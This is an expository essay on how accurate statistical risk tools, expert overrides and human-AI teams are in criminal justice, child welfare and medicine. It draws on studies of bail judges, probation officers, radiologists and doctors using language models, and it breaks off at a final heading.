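Violent reoffending after forensic psychiatric care gives a sense of the numbers. *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* puts it at 3,000 to 4,500 offences per 100,000 person-years, or 3 to 4.5 offences for every 100 people followed for a year. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 discharged patients will commit a violent offence within a year. An expert has an AUC of 0.60, which is typical of the pooled results for unaided judgment in the older reviews, and a rule has an AUC of 0.71. Both use a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of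 the patients who will not offend. If their risk scores follow bell curves of equal width, the results are roughly these:

| | Future offenders flagged | Future offenders missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 7 | 33 | 96 |
| Rule | 12 | 28 | 96 |

Replacing the expert with the rule would identify five more future offenders without adding false positives, a substantial improvement. But the rule would still miss 28 of the 40, and almost nine out of ten people it flags would not have offended.

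Tools for predicting violence can look much better than this in published studies. Palo Alto University reports that in a 2012 meta-analysis of 73 samples, 41% of people the tools classed as high risk went on to offend violently, and 91% of those classed as low risk did not. These figures imply that at least 9% of people in an average sample offended, since even the low-risk group offended at that rate. The 41% would be lower among patients who offend less often.

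More complex models have not clearly solved the problem. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 models from 38 studies and recommended none for use. The reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, but only three studies tested a model on data from another place or period. One model's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.69 when researchers tested it in a different area. Only eight studies reported calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match what happens. Without good calibration, staff cannot safely compare a predicted risk with a threshold for action, even if the model ranks people well.

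Rarity makes such models harder to build. A model needs enough examples of the event to separate real patterns from coincidences. Kozhevnikova and colleagues use a guideline of more than 20 events per variable, but half of the models had fewer than ten per variable. One used 37 variables to predict reoffending from a sample with only 46 violent reoffences. Experts have the same difficulty, since one clinician will usually see fewer events than a large database contains. There are no past cases of a nuclear attack by missile, so nobody can fit a rule to outcomes or check an officer's record against them.

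A model that predicts suicide can rank people well and still produce alerts that are nearly all false. Belsher and colleagues (2019) reviewed 64 models for predicting suicide attempts and deaths. Most scored at least 0.80 on overall measures of classification, but for most of the models that predicted deaths, no more than about 1% of the people flagged died by suicide. A hospital could reasonably offer everyone flagged a follow-up call, but could hardly justify detaining them on that evidence.

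It isn't clear that clinicians are more accurate than the models. Woodford and colleagues (2019) pooled eight studies in which clinicians judged, without a tool, whether patients would harm themselves after leaving hospital. The clinicians identified 31% of those who did and wrongly flagged 15% of those who did not. About 22% of the patients they flagged harmed themselves. That is far above the models' 1% for suicide, but repeated self-harm is much more common than suicide, so the higher figure doesn't show that clinicians are more accurate.

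### Can a less accurate expert still add something?

Even if a rule is more accurate than an expert, the two together may be more accurate than the rule alone. That depends on whether the expert knows anything useful that the rule leaves out.

Suppose 1,000 hospital patients have the same risk score, which corresponds to a 10% risk of collapse. A nurse visits them and is worried about 300, of whom 60 (20%) collapse. Among the other 700, 40 (just under 6%) collapse. If treatment is worthwhile only when the risk is above 15%, staff using the score alone would treat none of these patients, while staff who also used the nurse's judgment would treat the 300 at higher risk. The nurse's judgment could improve treatment decisions in this way even if, used alone across the whole hospital, it were much less accurate than the score.

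Conversely, a doctor who weighs the same test results the same way as the rule will be just as accurate but add nothing, because the two make the same errors. Comparing the accuracy of experts and rules does not measure how many errors they share.

In a doctoral dissertation on structured professional judgment, Chevalier (2017) tested whether assessors' judgment adds information to a risk score. In this method, an assessor scores a list of known risk factors, then uses judgment to make a final rating that doesn't have to follow the total. The final rating and the total score differed significantly in predictive power in only 8 of 69 samples, so they predicted about equally well when compared directly. But the final rating did contain information that the total missed. When Chevalier put both into the same statistical model, a higher final rating went with about twice the odds of the predicted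 outcome among people with the same total.

Those assessors had worked through each case in detail before rating it. Someone who spends a minute on an alert may have much less to add. An expert with useful information must also know when to rely on it. Studies of overrides test whether experts recognise the unusual cases in which the rule is wrong.

Among the diagnostic studies, Sanders and colleagues found five comparisons between a rule alone and a clinician who could use the rule and overrule it. In two, including one that used an appendicitis score, clinicians missed fewer diagnoses than the rule alone while clearing a similar share of patients. In another two, clinicians missed about as many diagnoses as the rule but produced more false positives. The fifth showed little difference. None of the studies compared clinicians who had the rule with clinicians who did not, so they could not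 show whether the rule improved clinicians' own decisions. Sanders and colleagues recommend testing that directly, ideally by randomly assigning patients to clinicians with or without the rule.

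## Do experts improve a score by overruling it?

Paul Meehl's 1954 book began the long comparison of experts with statistical rules, but it also contains the best argument for letting experts overrule them. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor says the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most predictions.

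An *override* is a person's decision not to follow the recommendation of a score or alert. A *broken-leg case* is one with a rare, decisive fact that the statistical rule omits. Experts would improve on the rule's accuracy if they could recognise such cases and override the rule only in those cases.

### What counts as a broken leg?

The fact must be strong enough to change the decision. If a score puts a patient's risk of collapse at 2%, and treatment is worthwhile only above 10%, a new fact must raise the odds more than fivefold to justify an override. People must also be able to recognise the fact reliably. Observers will rarely disagree about whether a leg is in a cast, but they may disagree about whether a prisoner has a "bad attitude". Finally, the formula must not already include the fact, either directly or through something closely related, or the expert will count it twice.

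In *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted Meehl's earlier argument that a rare, decisive fact, such as a broken leg, can justify overruling a prediction. But they argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a rule see too many such exceptions, and overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones. They thought clinicians who overrode the rule more sparingly might do better, though nobody had studied this adequately.

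The objection is partly about base rates. Suppose a formula predicts whether each of 1,000 people will reoffend. Ten are broken-leg cases in which the formula is wrong, and it is right about 80% of the others. An expert spots nine of the ten real exceptions, but also sees an exception in 5% of the ordinary cases and reverses those predictions. The expert corrects the nine errors and about ten more by luck, but makes about 40 correct predictions wrong, for a net increase of about 21 errors. The expert would reduce errors overall only by seeing false exceptions in fewer than about 1.5% of ordinary cases.

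### Overrides by probation officers

Most of the direct evidence comes from criminal justice, where many risk assessment tools let an officer change the risk level produced by the score. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight such tools. In the studies that analysed overridden cases separately, the AUC was 0.674 (95% CI 0.638 to 0.711) before the override and 0.593 (0.540 to 0.646) after it. These intervals leave the size of the fall uncertain, but the review found no overall improvement in prediction. The figures cover only the people whose level an officer changed, so the effect on a tool's accuracy for everyone it assesses is usually smaller.

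*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) covers 259,571 people under US federal supervision after a conviction. Officers scored each person on 15 risk factors, and the total put the person in one of four risk levels, from low to high. An officer who thought the level was wrong could change it with a supervisor's approval. Officers did so for 10.6% of people, and about 99% of the changes raised the level.

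| Type of override | People | Share rearrested within two years | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on sex offences | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The worst result came from a policy that allowed officers to raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence. Officers moved 93% of the people overridden under this policy to the highest level. That left little difference in level between them, and the AUC fell almost to 0.5. The group's rearrest rate was also below the study's overall rate of 18.9%. Discretionary overrides, a fairer test of individual judgment, reduced the AUC much less, from 0.67 to 0.63.

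The officers' written reasons suggest that few of these were broken-leg cases. The most common reason was substance abuse, given in 25% of the discretionary overrides, followed by mental health problems in 14%. More than half of the reasons concerned things the tool already measured, such as drug problems and criminal history. Officers may have felt that the tool gave these too little weight, but Cohen and colleagues call the result double-counting. Some reasons had little to do with risk. For example, an officer might raise someone's level because electronic monitoring would take more work.

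These figures could be unfair to the officers in two ways. First, the study counted any rearrest, but an officer might reasonably supervise someone more closely because a new offence, though unlikely, would be very serious. Second, closer supervision might have prevented some offences. Cohen and colleagues reject this second explanation because the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both the original and the adjusted levels, but both figures describe the same people, so they would match whether or not supervision worked. An earlier study of the same tool found that people whose levels were overridden reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level. The officers may have had no useful extra information, or they may have noticed extra risk and then reduced it.

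The few downward overrides look better. Officers moved 175 people down to the lowest level, and police rearrested 9.7% of them within two years. The rate was 20.6% among people with discretionary overrides whose scores had put them one level above the lowest. This suggests that officers who lowered a level often had a good reason, although the 9.7% represents only about 17 people. In a Canadian study by Guay and Parent (2018), however, the AUC among overridden cases fell even though officers lowered more people's levels (144) than they raised (93).

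Cohen and colleagues want officers to use overrides sparingly, and cite advice from tool developers to keep them below 10% of assessments, or perhaps 2% to 3%. They do not recommend a ban, because they worry that officers who could not change a level would manipulate the score instead, or supervise low-risk people more closely than the level requires.

### Judging decisions that hide their own outcomes

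In the supervision study, it was possible to check whether each person was arrested again. Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, a problem known as selective labels.

Assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score would fill the gap, but it could hide the skill that researchers are trying to measure. The judge may have detained some defendants because of something the score left out, such as a credible threat against a witness. Those defendants would have been more dangerous than their scores implied.

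In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases from a large city in the US mid-Atlantic. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges could override it for any reason. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

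A judge might override often just because they want to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% who had the lowest scores. The better method is the one whose released defendants commit less misconduct.

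The algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They used the fact that, within a given shift, the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random. The method works like this:

1. Take all defendants with scores below some cut-off. Because assignment was close to random, each judge's share of this group should be about equally risky.
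2. For each judge, plot the percentage of the group released against the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Fit a line through the 62 points and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates how much misconduct there would be if a judge released the whole group.
4. Repeat with other cut-offs, to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate the judges used.

If the analysis did not use random assignment, the same data would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

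Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

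The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Even if the judges had released everyone, the rate would have been lower, at 14.7%. The people they detained were therefore less likely, on average, to misbehave than the people they released. Releasing everyone would still have increased total misconduct, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants.

The main assumption is that the line can be safely extended. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only arrests for violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society. These judges were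 supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct, so the comparison is fairer than it would be for sentencing, where judges must also consider punishment and deterrence.

### What set the better judges apart?

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so luck alone does not explain their better performance. The better judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and experience, gender, race and politics did not predict performance. The only background characteristic that clearly mattered was having been a police officer, which made judges 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better ones.

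Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs, such as age and criminal record, in much the same way. The difference seems to come from their use of *private information*, meaning facts the judge had but the algorithm did not use. Most of it was in the written report that came with the score. The report listed the detailed charges, the defendant's address, and any concerns from a pretrial officer, such as mental illness or threats. Judges usually decided based on this report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

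To test the role of private information, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the other judges did worse than theirs. So whatever else the judges considered helped the first group and hurt the second. In a separate set of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) also found that a model trained to copy judges did better than the judges themselves, according to a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), *Man and Machine*. This can happen when a judge's general policy is reasonable but the departures from it are mostly noise.

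Some of the noise came from judges giving facts the wrong weight. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is very predictive of misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people the pretrial officer had raised concerns about, although both factors predict misconduct.

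The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. After they handled the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder, while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases, which are almost no evidence about the next defendant. Among all the judges, the fall was mostly in releases of people the algorithm rated low-risk, and it did not measurably reduce misconduct among those released. This is a good example of seeing a broken leg that isn't there, and it is especially worrying for rare events, because each one is likely to be memorable.

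In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave less weight to race and more to mental health, drug problems and financial resources when deciding whether to require money for release. In practice, they relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as drug treatment or supervision. This complicates the comparison, because treatment might prevent misconduct, and some of these judges may have been better at helping defendants than at predicting what they would do.

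Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on these differences suggestive. It would be hard to use it to choose which judges should have the power to override, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, even with hundreds of cases per judge and misconduct in about 15% of cases. For a much rarer event, it would take far longer to identify the people whose overrides help.

### Why a judge can beat a harsh recommendation

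In the Wisconsin bail trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge more accurate than the score alone, which seems to contradict these results. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The judge overruled the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases, usually because it was harsher than the judge thought right.

The two studies made different comparisons, though. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that releases the same share of people, so a judge could do better only by being better at identifying who was risky. The Wisconsin study used the recommendations as they were, so a judge could also do better just by being more lenient. If leniency was the main reason for the judge's advantage, the county could get much of the benefit by raising the score's threshold for recommending cash bail. We can't tell from the trial how much of the advantage came from leniency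 and how much from better prediction.

The comparison also depends on how bad each error is. For new crimes, the judge was clearly preferable to the score alone if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend. Below that ratio, it was unclear from the data which was better. The score was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 1:100 and 100:1.

It is less clear that the judge knew when to override the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the score recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended release. Seeing the recommendation did not measurably improve the judge's decisions in either group. They then calculated that the judge should see it only when a defendant had fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence. Even this policy would have reduced wrong decisions by only about one percentage point.

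Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk scores but that there is still little evidence on when this helps. The strongest studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States. Medicine offers some mixed evidence. Angelova and colleagues cite Abaluck and colleagues (2021), who found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification in patients' responses to treatment. They also cite Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, possibly because they know more.

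### Overrides and blame

The overrides discussed so far mostly looked like attempts to predict better, but a person who overrides a recommendation also takes on more of the blame if things go wrong. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a change in Kentucky's bail rules to test whether this added blame affects decisions.

Kentucky judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The method of calculating risk stayed the same. Because the recommendations followed directly from the risk levels, they should have made no difference if judges used the tool only for information.

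Judges became about 50% more likely to set lenient bail for these defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, so part of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases before the change. Allowing for this, the recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants close to the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also became about 15 percentage points more common for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, whose low risk must already have been obvious.

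Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If a judge releases someone on the state's advice and that person commits a crime, some of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation but don't directly measure judges' motives, and some judges may simply have deferred to official policy.

Fear of blame could also help explain why federal probation officers who override a risk level almost always raise it. An officer who lowers someone's risk level may have to answer for a later crime, but few people would complain that an officer supervised someone too closely. The same incentive could affect people who review alerts. If a hospital acts on every alert unless a nurse dismisses it, the nurse takes a personal risk by dismissing one. Nurses might therefore let false alerts through even when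 they can recognise them. An organisation that wants honest overrides has to protect people whose reasonable overrides turn out badly.

### When the score itself is wrong

The strongest evidence in favour of overrides comes from a technical fault in a child-welfare screening tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the tool in August 2016 to help hotline staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. It used government records to score each report from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or more on the same scale, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

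The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Database queries sometimes wrongly returned zero, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

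Staff decisions had moved closer to the tool's scores after the county introduced it, so staff weren't just ignoring it. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that staff had a slight tendency to go along with wrong scores in cases that needed a supervisor's approval to close. But staff overrode the tool appropriately in most cases and, in particular, did not overlook children whose risk it had underestimated.

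One likely reason these workers did so much better than most of the bail judges is that they had independent evidence. They had information from the caller and could look up the family's records themselves. If the tool had counted a parent's criminal convictions as zero, the workers might still have found them in the file. This is close to a real broken-leg case, in which an important fact is easy to recognise but missing from the calculation.

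The workers might not have needed to notice that anything was wrong. A worker who forms a view from the call and the records, and then gives the score some weight, will tend to disagree with the score more when it is wrong. The worker's judgment would then limit the damage from a faulty system even if nobody detected the fault.

However, the comparison treats the recalculated score as correct, so it shows that people can partly make up for a malfunction. They may still be unable to improve on a tool that works properly. Most of the errors were also small. Workers may do worse with a fault that produces plausible scores and leaves no trace in the records they check.

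People also don't always resist mistakes like these. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study of sentencing in Maryland, where some recommendations were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but for violent offences they became more lenient when a recommendation was mistakenly too lenient. A reviewer may therefore catch errors in one direction much better than in the other.

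It also matters whether staff pay attention to the score at all. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. If that is typical, a fault that changes one mid-range score to another may do little harm, but one that produces a falsely extreme score could change the decision.

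Experience may matter too. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced hotline workers made decisions closer to the scores than senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to call for an investigation in cases with similar scores and characteristics. This doesn't necessarily mean they had better judgment, and following the score more closely may improve decisions when the tool works. But if workers learn to recognise a wrong score by first handling cases without one, a hotline with high staff turnover could gradually lose the people who can do so.

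## Do people and AI together do better than the better of the two?

Allegheny County's hotline workers partly made up for a faulty tool, but a system that works properly might do better without a person. Researchers have compared people alone, AI systems alone and the two together in more than a hundred experiments. On average, people with AI advice do better than people without it, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

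### How large are the gains and losses?

Beating the person alone is augmentation, and beating the better of the two is synergy. Experiments measure performance in different ways, so researchers put the results on a common scale, often *Hedges' g*:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups. The full formula also includes a small correction for sample size. If doctors average 70% without advice and 76% with it, and the standard deviation is 10 points, g is about 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

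Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023:

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

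If scores follow a bell curve, the first row means that the average person with AI advice did better than about 74% of people without it. The second row is a demanding comparison because it uses whichever of the two turned out to be better. A hospital that doesn't yet know whether its doctors or its software are more accurate can't make that choice.

Synergy also varied with the type of task. It was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance. Reviewing an alert is a choice between fixed options. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference on average.

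In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87, so it is still unclear whether dividing the work helps.

### Knowing when to trust the AI

Two tasks from a single research project illustrate why relative skill might matter. The researchers used the same interface for both, and an AI of the same accuracy:

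| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Advice helped people in both tasks, by 9 and 14 percentage points. But people and AI together did better than either alone only in the bird task. For the hotel reviews, using the AI alone would have added another 4 points.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. The size of the difference can be roughly calculated by assuming that the person and the AI err independently, and that together they never solve a case that both would get wrong alone. For the birds, exactly one of them would be right in about 36% of cases. To reach 90% accuracy overall, people would have to side with whichever was right in 86% of those cases, whereas always trusting themselves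 would make them right in 61%. For the hotel reviews, people would have sided with whichever was right in only 60% of such cases, whereas always trusting the AI would have made them right in 69%.

### Did the experiments give people a fair chance?

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if they never find out whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the outcomes. Only 10 of the papers included any participants who got such feedback.

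Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations and feedback, synergy averaged +0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to +0.48) includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, it averaged −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11). This may be because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

This is only a correlation, because no study randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. The papers with feedback may also have had easier tasks, more motivated participants or AI systems whose mistakes were easier to spot. Berger and colleagues adjusted for the factors in the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. But those adjustments can't rule out differences that nobody recorded, and the positive estimate comes from only 24 of the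 370 effect sizes.

Participants may also have lacked the information they needed to decide well. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if an ideal reasoner could have worked out the best choice from what participants knew. That requires some information about how common each outcome is, how the AI's advice relates to the outcome, and how the researchers will score each choice. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

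Their example is someone who decides from a weather forecast whether to take an umbrella. Taking one on a day that turns out dry may still have been the best choice given the forecast. Similarly, a participant who flags a case with a 20% chance of cancer may consider a missed cancer far worse than a false positive. If the researchers count only correct answers without having told participants, this reasonable caution will look like poor judgment.

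The criticism applies more to explanations of the results than to the scores. If a person and an AI together got 69% of answers right and the AI alone got 73%, the AI alone did better by that measure, whatever the participants knew. But the gap might be much smaller, or reversed, if people knew the scoring rule and had time to learn.

### How two good forecasts can make a bad decision

Even someone who judges probabilities well could lose accuracy by combining their estimates with an AI's. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and an AI that are both calibrated, meaning that when either gives events a 60% chance, those events happen 60% of the time. A fixed rule then turns the two estimates into a yes or no, for instance by averaging them and saying yes above 50%. They proved that, in some settings, any such rule will be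 right less often than the less accurate of the two, unless it practically always follows the same one.

Their proof can be turned into a small example. A doctor and an AI rate 34 patients, six of whom have a disease. In each row of this table, the doctor gave the higher rating for half of the patients and the AI gave it for the other half:

| Higher rating | Lower rating | Patients | Patients with the disease | Average rating |
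|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 6 | 6 | 40% |
| 60% | 0% | 4 | 0 | 30% |
| 20% | 0% | 24 | 0 | 10% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor rates five patients at 60%, of whom three have the disease, and 15 patients at 20%, of whom three have it. The same is true of the AI. Deciding alone, either would say yes to the five patients rated at 60%, find three of the six people with the disease and be right about 29 of the 34 patients. The average of the two ratings never exceeds 40%, so the averaging rule always gives a no. It is right about 28 patients but misses all six patients who have the disease.

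Averaging gives only one fewer correct answer, but it is far worse for the patients because it misses three people whom either the doctor or the AI would have found alone.

A perfect rule for these patients is to say yes whenever neither the doctor nor the AI is certain that the patient is healthy. But nobody could discover this rule from the ratings alone, without records of what happened to past patients with each combination of ratings. The theorem is therefore a reason for a hospital to record the doctor's and the AI's judgments separately, along with the outcome, so that it can learn which to trust when they disagree.

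The theorem has one exception, which is that it is always safe to follow someone who is calibrated and completely certain. So an organisation could normally follow the AI and let a person overrule it only when they are certain, much as Meehl would have allowed for a broken leg. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because someone who is right in 95% of the cases where they feel that sure may be right far less often in the ones where the AI disagrees.

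The theorem covers the worst case, and averaging may still work well in most real settings. It also treats misses and false positives as equally bad, and Peng and colleagues leave open other ways of scoring. Combining judgments is safer if the errors are independent. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which mixed groups of people and AI systems diagnosed written cases most accurately, because people and AI tended to make different mistakes.

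### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how experts combine an AI's probabilities with their own. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. Depending on the patient, they also saw the AI's predictions, the clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

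The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Seeing its predictions moved their assessments about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so people had useful information that the AI lacked.

AI advice had no average effect because its gains and losses cancelled out. It helped when the AI rated a condition as very unlikely, and did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had confidently ruled out a condition.

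Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. In the model that best fits their behaviour, a prediction that should by itself have multiplied their estimate of the odds of disease by 10 multiplied it by only about 1.8.

The second mistake is double-counting. Radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had examined. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow that suggests it. The AI gives a probability of 30%, and the radiologist becomes more worried because this is above 10%. But if the AI usually gives 50% for patients with shadows like this one, 30% should make the radiologist slightly less worried.

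The researchers estimate that treating the AI as independent evidence pointed in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, AI advice made radiologists less accurate. Giving the AI too little weight would only have made its advice less helpful, so double-counting better explains the harm.

An ideal reasoner who combined the radiologist's assessment with the AI's would have had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Because real radiologists fell well short of 0.88, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that it would be best to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. When a missed diagnosis is very harmful, radiologists would handle about half of the cases, mostly without AI advice.

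Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* also reports Moehring's suggestion that a slightly weaker AI could make a better partner if it is trained on information the radiologist doesn't already have. Training people might also help. The participants saw 50 example predictions before they began, but the experiment did not test whether months of practice with feedback would correct either mistake.

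### Doctors working with language models

The image classifier in that experiment gives only probabilities. A language model can discuss a case and give reasons, which might help doctors judge when it is wrong. So far, trials have mostly found the familiar pattern, in which doctors improve with help but do not outperform the model alone.

In 2024, Goh and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving doctors GPT-4 for diagnosis. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 8, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) used the same cases but instructed GPT-4 to work more like a colleague. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then listed where they agreed and disagreed. In *Large language models improve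 physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), doctors answered dermatology questions first without help and then with an AI answer and its sources.

| Trial | Doctors in the analysis | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | 71% | 83% | 87.5% |

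The last figure is calculated from the published counts of who was right in each case. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between AI-assisted doctors and the AI alone could be due to chance.

The dermatology trial also shows how much room there was for synergy. Of 736 decisions, the doctor's first answer was right in 521, and the AI was right in another 171 where the doctor was wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would have scored 94%. After seeing the AI's answers, the doctors corrected 110 of their wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

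Doctors found the AI more persuasive when they thought a cited source supported its answer, whether or not the answer was right. When the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, doctors adopted its answer 77% of the time with apparent support and 34% of the time without it. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign support at random. Still, many wrong answers may also have sources, so checking for a source may not be enough to catch them.

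The order of work can also undermine independence. Everett and colleagues had the AI go first for some doctors and second for others. In a sample of cases where the AI went second and had access to the doctor's answers, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the doctor's own answers.

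The gap remains with more recent models. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised study in which 101 general doctors wrote plans for real cases that other doctors had sent to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but assisted doctors still scored below many AI systems working alone. They often left out the AI's good suggestions. If they had included them, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' plans and the AI's, so the doctors had something to add.

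Some models now score much higher than doctors on written cases when each works alone. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the best model scored 90.3 out of 100 for its choice of diagnostic tests in primary care, and doctors scored 66.9. For initial treatment, the scores were 86.6 and 61.2. The weakest model scored 62.9 for treatment, only 1.7 points above the doctors.

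### What happens as the AI improves?

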